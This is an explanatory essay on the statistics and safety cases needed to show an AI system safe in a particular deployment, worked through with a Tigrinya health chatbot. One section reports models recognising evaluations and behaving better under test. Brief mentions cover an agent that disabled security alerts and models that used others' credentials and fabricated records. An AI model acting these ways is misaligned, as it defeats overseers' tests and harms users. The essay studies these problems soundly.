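If a system has no failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. A claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 uses therefore needs 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about $4.7/n$, and the claim needs 47,000 trials.

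Suppose a developer wants to make that claim for every combination of 20 languages and 10 types of harm. Those 200 domains would need 6 million trials. If the developer instead spreads 30,000 trials evenly across the domains, each gets 150, and finding no failures in a domain only limits its failure rate to 2 percent.

The 6 million trials still don't support the claim that all 200 domains are safe at once. Each bound has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so as many as ten of the 200 could be wrong on average. The Bonferroni correction deals with this by dividing the 5 percent among the 200 claims, which leaves 0.025 percent for each:

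$$\frac{-\ln(0.05/200)}{n} \approx \frac{8.3}{n}$$

With 150 trials per domain, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 2 percent to about 5.5 percent. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 in every domain now takes 83,000 trials per domain, or 16.6 million across all 200 domains.

Requiring test runs with no failures can also reject good systems. A system that fails once in 100,000 uses has a tenth of the failure rate the claim allows, but it has a 26 percent chance of at least one failure in 30,000 trials. Across 200 domains, it would fail at least once in about 52. A more sensible plan allows up to two failures in 63,000 trials in each domain, which supports the same claim for each domain separately. The system would pass in about 195 of the 200 domains.

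A large developer can run millions of trials if each is a single prompt and another model grades the responses. The multilingual jailbreak study graded 1.9 million responses this way. But graders miss some failures, and if a grader catches only a share $q$ of them, a run of $n$ trials with no detected failures gives an upper bound of $3/(qn)$ on the failure rate. A grader that misses half the failures therefore doubles the bound. High overall agreement with human graders doesn't show that $q$ is high, because most responses are safe and easy to agree on.

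### Borrowing evidence from other domains

A developer who can't afford 30,000 trials in every domain can use results from the others. *Partial pooling* treats a domain's failure rate as one draw from a family of similar rates. In a simple version, a domain with $x$ failures in $n$ trials gets the estimate

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k\,m + x}{k + n}$$

where $m$ is the average failure rate across the family and $k$ measures how alike its members are. The other domains in effect contribute $k$ extra trials. If their rates are close together, $k$ is large and the estimate stays near the average. If their rates are far apart, $k$ is small and the domain depends on its own data.

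If the average rate is 0.1 percent and $k$ is 1,000, a domain with 150 clean trials gets an estimate of 0.09 percent and an upper limit of about 0.26 percent. Its own trials alone would give an upper limit of 2 percent.

The saving depends on assuming that nobody had a reason, before seeing the results, to expect this domain to be worse than the rest. A worse domain that fails 2 percent of the time would typically fail 3 times in 150 trials, and the formula would estimate its rate at 0.35 percent, nearly six times too low. Partial pooling is least accurate for unusual domains, which are the ones critics of the reassuring argument worry about.

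It also needs some observed failures. If none of the 200 domains has any, testers can't estimate how much the domains' failure rates differ, and they have to guess $k$. They can partly solve this by measuring a milder, more common failure and assuming that the severe one varies between domains in the same way.

How tests are grouped into families matters too. Xu and colleagues tampered with the information given to AI agents and found that changes to the same source, such as the user's request, damaged similar tasks, while the tasks damaged by changes of the same type, such as omissions, were less alike. It therefore makes more sense to pool those results by source.

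### Predicting a domain left out

Developers can check whether the domains in a family are alike enough to pool. With 200 domains, they fit the statistical model to 199, predict a range for the failure rate in the one left out, and compare that range with the trials there. They repeat this for each domain. If the ranges are meant to hold 95 percent of the time, about 10 of the 200 should miss. If 40 miss, the domains differ more than the model assumes, and nobody should use the model to skip testing.

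The data a developer leaves out should differ from the rest in the same way the new deployment will. A company that has tested its system in clinics in five countries and wants to enter a sixth should leave out a whole country at a time. Leaving out one clinic tests only whether results carry over between clinics in the same country.

The predictions have to get the failure rates right as well as the order. The multilingual study's predictions for hidden languages ranked responses well, but a forecast that put every failure rate ten times too low could rank them equally well.

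The tests of agents with faulty inputs show that results from one kind of task may not transfer to another. On banking, consulting and law tasks, Xu and colleagues found that changes to written procedures did the most damage, and that irrelevant additions were the most damaging type of change. On tasks with ordinary software tools, changes to the user's request did the most damage, and missing information was the most damaging type. These averages cover only five models. Still, a tester who used the first set of results to plan the second test would have spent most of the trials on less damaging faults.

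### Forecasting behaviour too rare to see

Counting failures loses information because it treats a query that nearly produced a harmful answer the same as one that never could. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) instead estimates each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability that the query produces the behaviour in question. Language models assign a probability to every piece of text they might write, so a tester can calculate how likely a particular harmful answer is without waiting for it to appear.

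The forecast then fits an extreme-value distribution to the few queries with the highest probabilities. This distribution describes how the largest value in a sample grows with the sample's size. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has one chance in 100 million of producing the behaviour, the worst of 1,000 has one in 10,000, and the worst of 10,000 has one in 100. The number of zeros in the odds halves with each step. If the pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 has one chance in 10, and the worst of a million about one in 3. A test that asked each of the 10,000 queries once would probably have found nothing, but a million real queries would almost certainly produce the behaviour.

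The forecast assumes that the top few queries already show the pattern that the rarest ones follow, and that future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries are representative for many kinds of risk, and suggest building test sets from previous usage or a small trial release. This approach suits an established product better than a new domain. For example, a forecast made from English queries gives no assurance of safety for Hausa speakers.

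Testers can instead search for queries that cause the behaviour. Jones and colleagues point out that a search can find cases too rare to happen in practice, and can miss real ones by searching the wrong kinds of query.

### Evidence from use, and its limits

Some of the trials can come from the deployment itself. A hospital that sees 300 emergency patients a day could run a triage model in the background, with nobody acting on its advice, and collect 30,000 trials in 100 days. These trials would involve the hospital's own patients and staff. But if 1 percent of the patients speak a particular language, the hospital would have only 300 trials for them, and even with no failures it could conclude only that the failure rate in that group is at most 1 percent.

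Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability, can shorten the wait if there is already some reason for confidence. An assessor rarely has a full set of beliefs about every possible failure rate, but may be able to defend one statement, such as "I am 90 percent sure that this system fails no more than once in 100,000 uses". The method then assumes the worst about everything left unsaid. If $\theta$ is the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is at most $\varepsilon$, then after $n$ clean uses the confidence that it is at most some higher limit $b$ is at least

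$$\frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-n(b-\varepsilon)}}$$

With $\theta$ at 90 percent, $\varepsilon$ at one in 100,000 and $b$ at one in 10,000, the hospital needs about 8,300 clean uses for 95 percent confidence, which takes 28 days. With $\theta$ at 50 percent it needs about 32,700, so a weak opinion doesn't reduce the testing needed. The 90 percent has to be based on relevant evidence, such as the same model's record in similar hospitals. An assessor who bases it on a good pooled result is assuming that this hospital matches the average.

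Actual use also reveals failures that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts because a user had told it not to send Slack messages. But OpenAI warns that detecting rare failures may take long observation, that its monitors may miss some, and that its own researchers' work may not resemble other people's.

For very rare failures, no realistic amount of testing is enough. In 1993 Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, who study software reliability, considered the standard for critical aircraft systems, which is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this would take 3 billion clean hours, or about 340,000 years. They also showed that an assessor who starts out ignorant and watches a system run for some period without failure should give it only about even odds of running for the same period again. The same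 result follows from an older formula by Laplace, in which $n$ clean uses give another $n$ clean uses a probability of

$$\frac{n+1}{2n+1} \approx \frac{1}{2}$$

Littlewood and Strigini considered other evidence, such as the record of earlier products and the quality of the design process, and concluded that it could not close such a large gap. Few AI deployments face a standard that strict, but a service that handles a billion requests a day would still fail once a day on average if it failed on one request in a billion.

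### Attackers, repeats and updates

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble real use. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing which domain to target. Suppose 199 of the 200 domains never fail and one fails 2 percent of the time. If ordinary users are spread evenly over the domains, they see one failure in 10,000 uses. An attacker who finds the weak domain needs about 50 tries to cause a failure. For a claim about attacks, the tester therefore needs to know how much effort it takes to break the weakest domain, which is why the UK AI Security Institute reports expert hours.

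OpenAI automates part of this search with auditor agents, which change a task, observe how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating replacement records. If such a search finds nothing, the rule of three doesn't apply, because trials chosen this way aren't a random sample.

Repeated trials are a quieter problem. A developer may reach 30,000 by running 300 prompts 100 times each. If the results of repeated runs have a correlation of $\rho$ and each prompt runs $r$ times, the trials are worth roughly

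$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (r-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation $\rho$ is 0.5, the 30,000 trials provide about as much evidence as 600 independent ones, and a test with no failures bounds the failure rate at 0.5 percent instead of 0.01 percent. Failures that share one cause, like the school bus fault in Waymo's fleet, have a correlation close to 1.

Updates are the most common problem, since developers change their models far more often than anyone could run 6 million trials. OpenAI says the evidence that established confidence in one generation "may no longer be sufficient for the ...". Its GPT-6.2 models are an example. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's system card reports that the company adjusted the models' refusals of high-risk requests after seeing them resist jailbreaks less well than before.

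A tester could still count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. If the fraction is a fifth, 30,000 clean trials on the previous version count as 6,000, and the new version needs 24,000 more to reach 30,000. The tester can check the fraction the same way as pooling, by predicting each past version's results from the version before it. OpenAI also takes real conversations, with personal details removed, and has each new model continue them from the same point. Retesting then takes less work, and the mix of tasks stays constant.

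### Models that notice the test

All of these calculations assume that the model behaves in a test as it does in use. Let $s$ be the share of trials that a model recognises as tests, and suppose the worst, that it behaves perfectly in those. Only the other trials are informative, so a clean run gives a bound of

$$\frac{3}{(1-s)\,n}$$

According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, testing by the UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time. In the worst case, where the model never fails a test it recognises, 30,000 clean trials would support a claim of one failure in 2,000 instead of one in 10,000. If it recognised every test, no number of trials would be enough. Reading the model's output helps little, because it mentioned being tested in only 2.3 percent of interactions, down from 11 percent for its predecessor.

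More models are learning to recognize when they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a research lab's finding that Chinese models went in a few months from almost never noticing tests to nearly matching American ones. According to OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by thezvi, the model showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi concludes that future versions will always know they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. That is plausible, but an increase between two versions doesn't establish it.

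Noticing a test matters only if it changes a model's behaviour, and the evidence on that is mixed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, while adding awareness made it rarer. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when told at the start of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, whose rate fell from 57 percent to 53. Peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and calls it very tentative.

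*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study by OpenAI researchers, compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real tasks. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest in the models that most often misstated the test's purpose. In an experiment, telling a model it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score. Telling it the correct objective and telling it an incorrect one both changed its score substantially, in opposite directions.

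The two results may be consistent. The line added for Fable 5.2 mentioned a test, but also that the test measured behaviour, which is a strong hint at the right answer. If that hint explains the drop, results depend on how well a model guesses what the tester wants, so tests will make good guessers look better than they are and bad guessers look worse. In both cases, more trials don't correct the error, because it is the same in every trial.

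OpenAI's remedy is to make tests more realistic, but it warns that an environment one generation of models treats as real may look artificial to the next. Even a replayed conversation can reveal that it is a test if the simulated replies from software tools are slightly inconsistent. OpenAI is also starting to directly track the gap between tests and use. A deployer could do the same for one domain by comparing a sample of real cases with the test cases meant to represent them.

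*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Chen and colleagues, 2025) recommends using game theory to design tests. Suppose a system gains $G$ from misbehaving unnoticed in real use and loses $L$ if it misbehaves in a test. If it thinks the probability of being in a test is $t$, misbehaving is worthwhile only when $(1-t)G > tL$. If the loss is ten times the gain, $t$ must be below about 9 percent. The developer can therefore deter misbehavior even if the system sometimes recognizes tests, as long as in real use it always thinks there is at least that much chance it is being tested. It is unclear whether current models weigh gains and losses this way.

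If tests can't be trusted, safety depends more on monitoring deployed systems, which is also getting harder. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. Days earlier, the institute had written to the British government that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

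### What rate to show

One failure in 10,000 was only an example. The rate that a deployment has to show depends on how many failures people there can tolerate and how many they can undo. Let $N$ be the number of uses a year, $c$ the share of failures that someone catches or reverses before they do harm, and $T$ the number of harmful failures a year that the people affected could accept. The failure rate must then be at most

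$$\frac{T}{N(1-c)}$$

and by the rule of three, showing it takes $3N(1-c)/T$ clean trials. If nobody catches anything and one failure a year is acceptable, the test must be as large as three years of use.

The table applies this to four invented deployments.

| Deployment | Uses a year | Harmful failures accepted | Share caught | Highest failure rate | Clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting emails that staff read before sending | 100,000 | 1,000 a year | 90% | 1 in 10 | 30 |
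| Approving small refunds | 50,000 | 50 a year | 80% | 1 in 200 | 600 |
| Emergency triage, checked by a nurse | 50,000 | 1 in ten years | 90% | 1 in 50,000 | 150,000 |
| Emergency triage, unchecked | 50,000 | 1 in ten years | 0% | 1 in 500,000 | 1.5 million |

The email tool comes close to Christiano's low-stakes condition. Its developer can safely learn most of what it needs to know after release, because a refund paid in error can be recovered. For unchecked triage, the evidence has to come before release, because the harm from a missed heart attack usually can't be undone. Collecting that evidence would take 30 years of the hospital's own patients.

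Few hospitals will wait that long, or even the three years that the checked version needs. They can use evidence from similar hospitals if predictions for hospitals left out of the fit have held up. They can also limit the tool to the kinds of patient for which they have enough trials, or have a second nurse check the cases it marks as not urgent. But the nurse's 90 percent catch rate needs its own evidence, because a nurse who has seen the tool get thousands of patients right may stop looking closely. If her catch rate falls to 50 percent, the tool has to make a fifth as many errors to keep patients as safe.

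## Deployment-specific evidence in safety cases, standards and law

To support a safety claim, someone has to explain how a tolerable failure rate, a test of it and a nurse who catches mistakes fit together. In nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries, companies do this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965.

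A safety case applies to a system in a particular setting. The same triage software may have a sound safety case in a hospital where a nurse checks its advice but not in one where nobody does. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) therefore treats scope as one of a safety case's four components, along with objectives, arguments and evidence.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how the parts of a safety case connect, using the example of an argument that a model lacks dangerous hacking skills. The writer of a safety case breaks a claim into sub-claims until each one rests on evidence. Side-claims record assumptions, such as that the list of sub-claims is complete. Defeaters record reasons a claim might be false despite the evidence for it.

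A pooled result can be used in such an argument only with a side-claim that this deployment resembles the average. The side-claim is close to the second premise of the reassuring argument, and in a safety case someone has to state and defend it.

### A chatbot enters Tigrinya

Suppose a regional health service in Sweden runs a chatbot that answers patients' questions in Swedish, and wants to offer it in Tigrinya too. The service expects 2,000 Tigrinya messages a month, about 40 of them describing an emergency. Its top claim might be: "When adults in this region write in Tigrinya about common illnesses and medicines, the chatbot and the nurses who read the conversations it flags will together miss no more than one emergency a year."

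| Sub-claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| It understands Tigrinya as these patients write it | Real messages to the health service, with Tigrinya speakers checking the replies | All the messages came from fluent writers |
| It recognises emergencies | Emergency messages from clinicians and former patients, scored apart from routine ones | Patients describe symptoms in ways the testers didn't think of |
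| Its advice on medicines is safe | Physicians' ratings of its answers, with an interpreter | One mistranslated word affects many answers |
| It stays safe in long conversations | Whole conversations in Tigrinya, of realistic length | Simulated patients write unlike real ones |
| It hands over cases outside its scope | Test messages from or about children, and in other languages | A 14-year-old doesn't mention her age |
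| Staff find the failures that get through | Calls to a random sample of patients, including those the chatbot didn't flag | Patients who came to harm don't answer |

Clinical safety work normally starts from particular harms like these. When Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) assessed an AI that recommends treatment for sepsis, they defined four clinical hazards in treating the condition (*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*).

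Evidence about emergencies is the hardest to collect. If the chatbot recognises all of 300 test emergencies, then by the rule of three it could still miss up to about five real ones a year. To support the top claim, it would have to recognise all of 1,440 test emergencies, as many as it would receive in three years of use. The health service could instead send every message that mentions chest pain, breathing or pregnancy straight to a nurse, so that fewer emergencies depend on the model.

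A small test can be enough to rule out using a chatbot for advice on medicines. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), physicians rated four chatbots' answers to 222 patient questions. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5 percent for Claude to 13 percent for GPT-4o and Llama 3. Even 5 percent is too high, though newer models may do much better.

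The tests also have to run the chatbot in the set-up the health service will use. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) compared several set-ups. Models made high-risk errors on 12.0 percent of questions when they answered from memory, 9.6 percent with standard retrieval, where software looks up the reference material, and 2.6 percent when they received clean, relevant evidence. A more elaborate set-up, in which the model works as an agent, was slightly more accurate than standard retrieval (78.1 percent against 76.0) but made slightly more high-risk errors (10.3 percent), though both differences are small enough to be chance. The gap between standard retrieval and clean evidence is too large to be chance, and it matters here because a health service may have excellent reference material in Swedish and very little in Tigrinya.

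### Where the average may enter

Six months later the developer releases a new version that is more robust on average. The health service can reasonably use that fact to decide which model to test first and to support an argument that the new version is no worse than the old one. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes this kind of argument in its classification.

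But three things have to accompany it:

1. Results for both versions on the same Tigrinya messages, with the same instructions and reference material.
2. A count of the answers that the new version newly gets wrong, along with the ones it fixes.
3. Evidence that the old version was itself acceptable in Tigrinya.

Suppose the old version gives 12 unsafe answers to 1,000 messages, and the new one fixes nine of those but adds four, so the total falls to seven. If all four new failures concern medicines in pregnancy, the upgrade may still be right, but the service's staff need to know before the switch so that a nurse can take those questions.

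When the chatbot is first offered in Tigrinya, there is no old version to compare it with, so the baseline is whatever patients do now, which may be a phone call through an interpreter or getting no advice at all. A good average doesn't show how the chatbot compares with either. However, if a developer's past gains in other languages have reliably predicted gains in languages left out of the analysis, the developer deserves some trust and could justify running fewer local trials.

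A safety case should also state when it needs to be reopened. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* attaches reassessment criteria to each group of claims, because a technically unchanged system can become unsuitable as a patient's condition changes. The Tigrinya service should reopen its case when the model version changes, when a new group of refugees writes a different dialect, or when nurses correct twice as many answers in a month as usual.

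### Operational design domains

Developers of driverless cars formally state a system's setting in an *operational design domain*, a written list of the conditions under which the system is meant to work. The list might limit a car to mapped city streets, speeds below 45 miles an hour and weather without snow.

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares how industry standards use the idea. The international standard ISO 21448 covers cars that are dangerous even though nothing has broken, because their sensors or their specification fall short. It directs developers to look for conditions that trigger such failures, such as low sun shining into a camera, and to keep reducing the number of unknown dangerous situations until the remaining risk is reasonable. The standard's list of conditions limits what developers have to consider.

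UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, requires companies to make a safety case for a given use in a given environment and to assess the risk of the vehicle as a whole. It lists many unusual conditions for them to consider. Because some uncertainty will remain at launch, it also requires them to track measures of safety performance on the road and use what they learn to revise the design.

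Koopman and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, think a written limit isn't enough. A pilot keeps an aircraft out of weather it can't handle, but a driverless car has to recognise for itself that it has left its domain, perhaps because of a sudden downpour, and then do something safe. Recognising this is especially difficult for machine learning. If few people in the training data wear yellow, a car may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person, and then it won't notice that anything is unusual. Koopman and Widen would drop the "given environment" from the definition of a safety case, so that the argument must also cover what happens outside the listed conditions.

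Their point applies more strongly to chatbots because it is harder to tell when a chatbot is being used outside its domain. Snow is visible, but a chatbot can't see a patient's age, and people switch languages mid-sentence. If a health service lists "adults with common illnesses" as its chatbot's domain but lets it answer anyone about anything, the service isn't enforcing that limit.

### Fewer deaths, different victims

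Koopman and Widen argue that even in the right setting, being safer on average doesn't make a system acceptably safe. They imagine driverless cars that halve total road deaths while doubling the number of pedestrians killed.

In a hypothetical city, annual road deaths would fall from 100 to 50, but pedestrian deaths would rise from 20 to 40. Deaths among everyone else would fall from 80 to 10. Pedestrians would bear twice the risk so that people in cars could be safer, and many pedestrians would neither have chosen the change nor benefit from it.

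They propose to treat safety as a set of constraints a system must meet, one of which is an acceptable total risk. Others could limit the risk to a particular group or forbid particular behaviour, such as rolling through stop signs. Their evidence includes a driver-assistance system that was involved in at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles, with 15 injuries and one death. They also cite 74 cases in which San Francisco's fire department reported robotaxis interfering with its work. Eleven were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district, though this may reflect its unusually high number of emergency calls. They add that none of the city's reported incidents definitively harmed anyone.

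The best reply is that people also die during a delay. In the example, waiting a year for a fix would save 20 pedestrians, but 70 other people would die. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation made this argument with simulations in 2017. In most scenarios, allowing self-driving cars onto the road once they were somewhat safer than the average human driver saved more lives over the following decades than waiting until they were nearly perfect.

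That reply is strong when the only choices are to release the system or hold it back, but usually there are others. The city could keep the cars off streets with many pedestrians, or cap their speed there, and still save most of the 70 lives while it waits for the fix. A company can't reject such a limit by appealing to the harm of delay, because the limit delays very little. If no such limit works, I think the numbers in the example justify release, with public pressure and funding for the fix, but people who give more weight to imposed risk could reasonably disagree.

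Constraints also have a weakness, because with enough subgroups, somebody will always find one that did worse, as happened in the searches for reversed subsets. A constraint therefore has to name its group before the data come in, and the group has to be large enough to measure. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) suggests, as a workable minimum, comparing the car with human drivers under the conditions where it will operate, instead of with a national average, and checking whether vulnerable road users face more risk. By that standard, Waymo's record on pedestrians is good.

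### What the law requires

Article 10(4) of the EU's AI Act requires that the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system take account of "the specific geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" of its intended use. Under Article 13, a provider's instructions to deployers must state, "when appropriate", how the system performs for the specific groups it is meant for.

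Article 10(4) applies only as far as the intended purpose requires, and a provider can argue that breaking down the Article 13 figures by language isn't appropriate. Because Article 10(4) concerns data, a provider could include plenty of Tigrinya in the data, get poor results in that language and still comply with the paragraph, though other articles require suitable accuracy and robustness. The Article 13 figures go to the deployer, and patients may never see them.

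Neither duty applies yet. Both were due in August 2026, but amendments that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, a category that included medical devices in the original Act.

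The US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that companies report performance for relevant patient subgroups, test on data from several clinical sites, and plan how to monitor the device after release. Companies may take another approach if it satisfies the agency. A separate FDA policy lets a company get approval in advance for a planned set of changes, which suits software that is updated often.

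Whether these rules cover a chatbot depends largely on what its maker intends it for. The Tigrinya service, which advises patients about symptoms, would probably count as a medical device in both the United States and Europe, but a general assistant that people happen to ask about chest pain usually would not. Millions of patients already use such assistants for medical advice, so much of this use probably falls outside the rules that require evidence about settings.

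### What one system card breaks down

A deployer that wants evidence about a general model has to start with what the developer publishes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, is among the most detailed of these publications. It reports results separately for some conditions and pools them for others.

Anthropic reports results for attacks on agents separately for coding, computer use and web browsing. It reports conversation tests by type of harm, with separate sections on child safety, self-harm and eating disorders. But for the main test of harmful requests, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, it gives one figure of 96.94 percent harmless responses for Fable 5 without added instructions. Anthropic notes elsewhere in the card that output quality varies by language.

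The overall failure rate of 3.06 percent allows a rate of up to 21 percent in any one of the seven languages, if each has an equal share of the prompts. It sets no limit on the rate for a single policy area in a single language, because there are 112 such combinations. Nothing suggests that any language is that bad, but the operator of a Hindi-language service can't rule it out from the card. The seven languages are Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, so the figure provides no evidence about Tigrinya, or about Swahili and Javanese, which caused problems for other models.

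The self-harm results show why the breakdown matters. The table gives the percentage of responses to single prompts that were safe, and the percentage of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

| Model | Single prompts, no added instructions | Conversations, no added instructions | Conversations on claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.65 | 74 | 82 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 99.60 | 70 | not offered there |
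| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.21 | 61 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99.34 | 58 | 96 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 99.67 | 54 | not offered there |

The five models score nearly the same on single prompts. In conversations without added instructions, Mythos 5, the most capable model Anthropic had trained, scored lowest. The margins of error are 9 to 14 points, so the ranking of models with similar scores means little, but a clinic could not use these results to support an expectation that the newest model would be the safest here.

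Fable 5's score rose from 58 to 96 percent on claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat service, where standing instructions tell the model how to handle such conversations. Part of the gain may be specific to this kind of test, because Anthropic had revised the instructions to correct faults its reviewers found. A health service that builds its own product on the model doesn't get these instructions automatically. Anthropic encourages such developers to add comparable safeguards, and a safety case for their product would need results with those safeguards in place.

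### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026 after the summer's incidents, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation at an earlier stage, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI developers will struggle to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

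The documents would cover how the developer trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond to it. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time.

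In their dissenting report, Feakins and colleagues warn of a real danger, "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made. They also criticise AI developers for arguing that a finished model is safe because tests found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and that the tests only confirm it. Starting the safety case during training partly meets that criticism, but the people with the veto still work for the company.

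A training run is also a kind of deployment, and a comparatively easy one to describe because it has known tools, known limits and one operator. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out internal and external deployment. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before outside release. But outside release is a single stage in that scheme, covering users as different as a bank's software team and a Tigrinya speaker with chest pain.

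### Who should pay for local evidence

Local evidence takes more work per person where fewer people benefit. If each of the 1,440 Tigrinya emergency messages takes five minutes to write and two clinicians three minutes each to check, the test requires about 260 hours, or six to seven weeks of full-time work. That is 39 seconds of work for each of the 24,000 messages expected in the first year. For a Swedish service with 2 million messages a year, a test of the same size would require half a second of work per message.

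If the costs for each language have to be covered separately, the smallest languages will go without. If the developer has to cover the costs for all of them, it may withdraw from the smallest, and their speakers will use a general assistant that nobody has tested for them. Either outcome causes the same kind of harm as delay, on a smaller scale.

It makes sense to divide testing costs by who can reuse the results. The developer can reuse evidence that its model understands Tigrinya and refuses dangerous requests in it, since every customer with Tigrinya-speaking users needs that evidence. The developer also earns money in each market and can fix the problems the tests find. The health service has to test its own reference material, handovers and nurses, because nobody else can. For languages with too few customers to interest a developer, public money is the realistic source of funding.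 A government that funds a test set should let other clinics use it, but keep part of it secret so that developers can't train on the answers.

Monitoring also needs a budget. Francesca Rossi, head of responsible AI at IBM, which sells AI governance software, warns that human oversight becomes symbolic when the people doing it are overloaded or lack the right information (IBM, 2026). One example is a nurse who reads Tigrinya conversations through a translation tool late in a shift.

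The health service can also start before all the evidence is in. For the first months, the chatbot could draft replies in Tigrinya while a nurse and an interpreter approve each one. This would be slower and cost more per message than the finished service, but patients would get answers from the first day, and each draft the nurse corrects would become a test case from the setting where the chatbot will be used.
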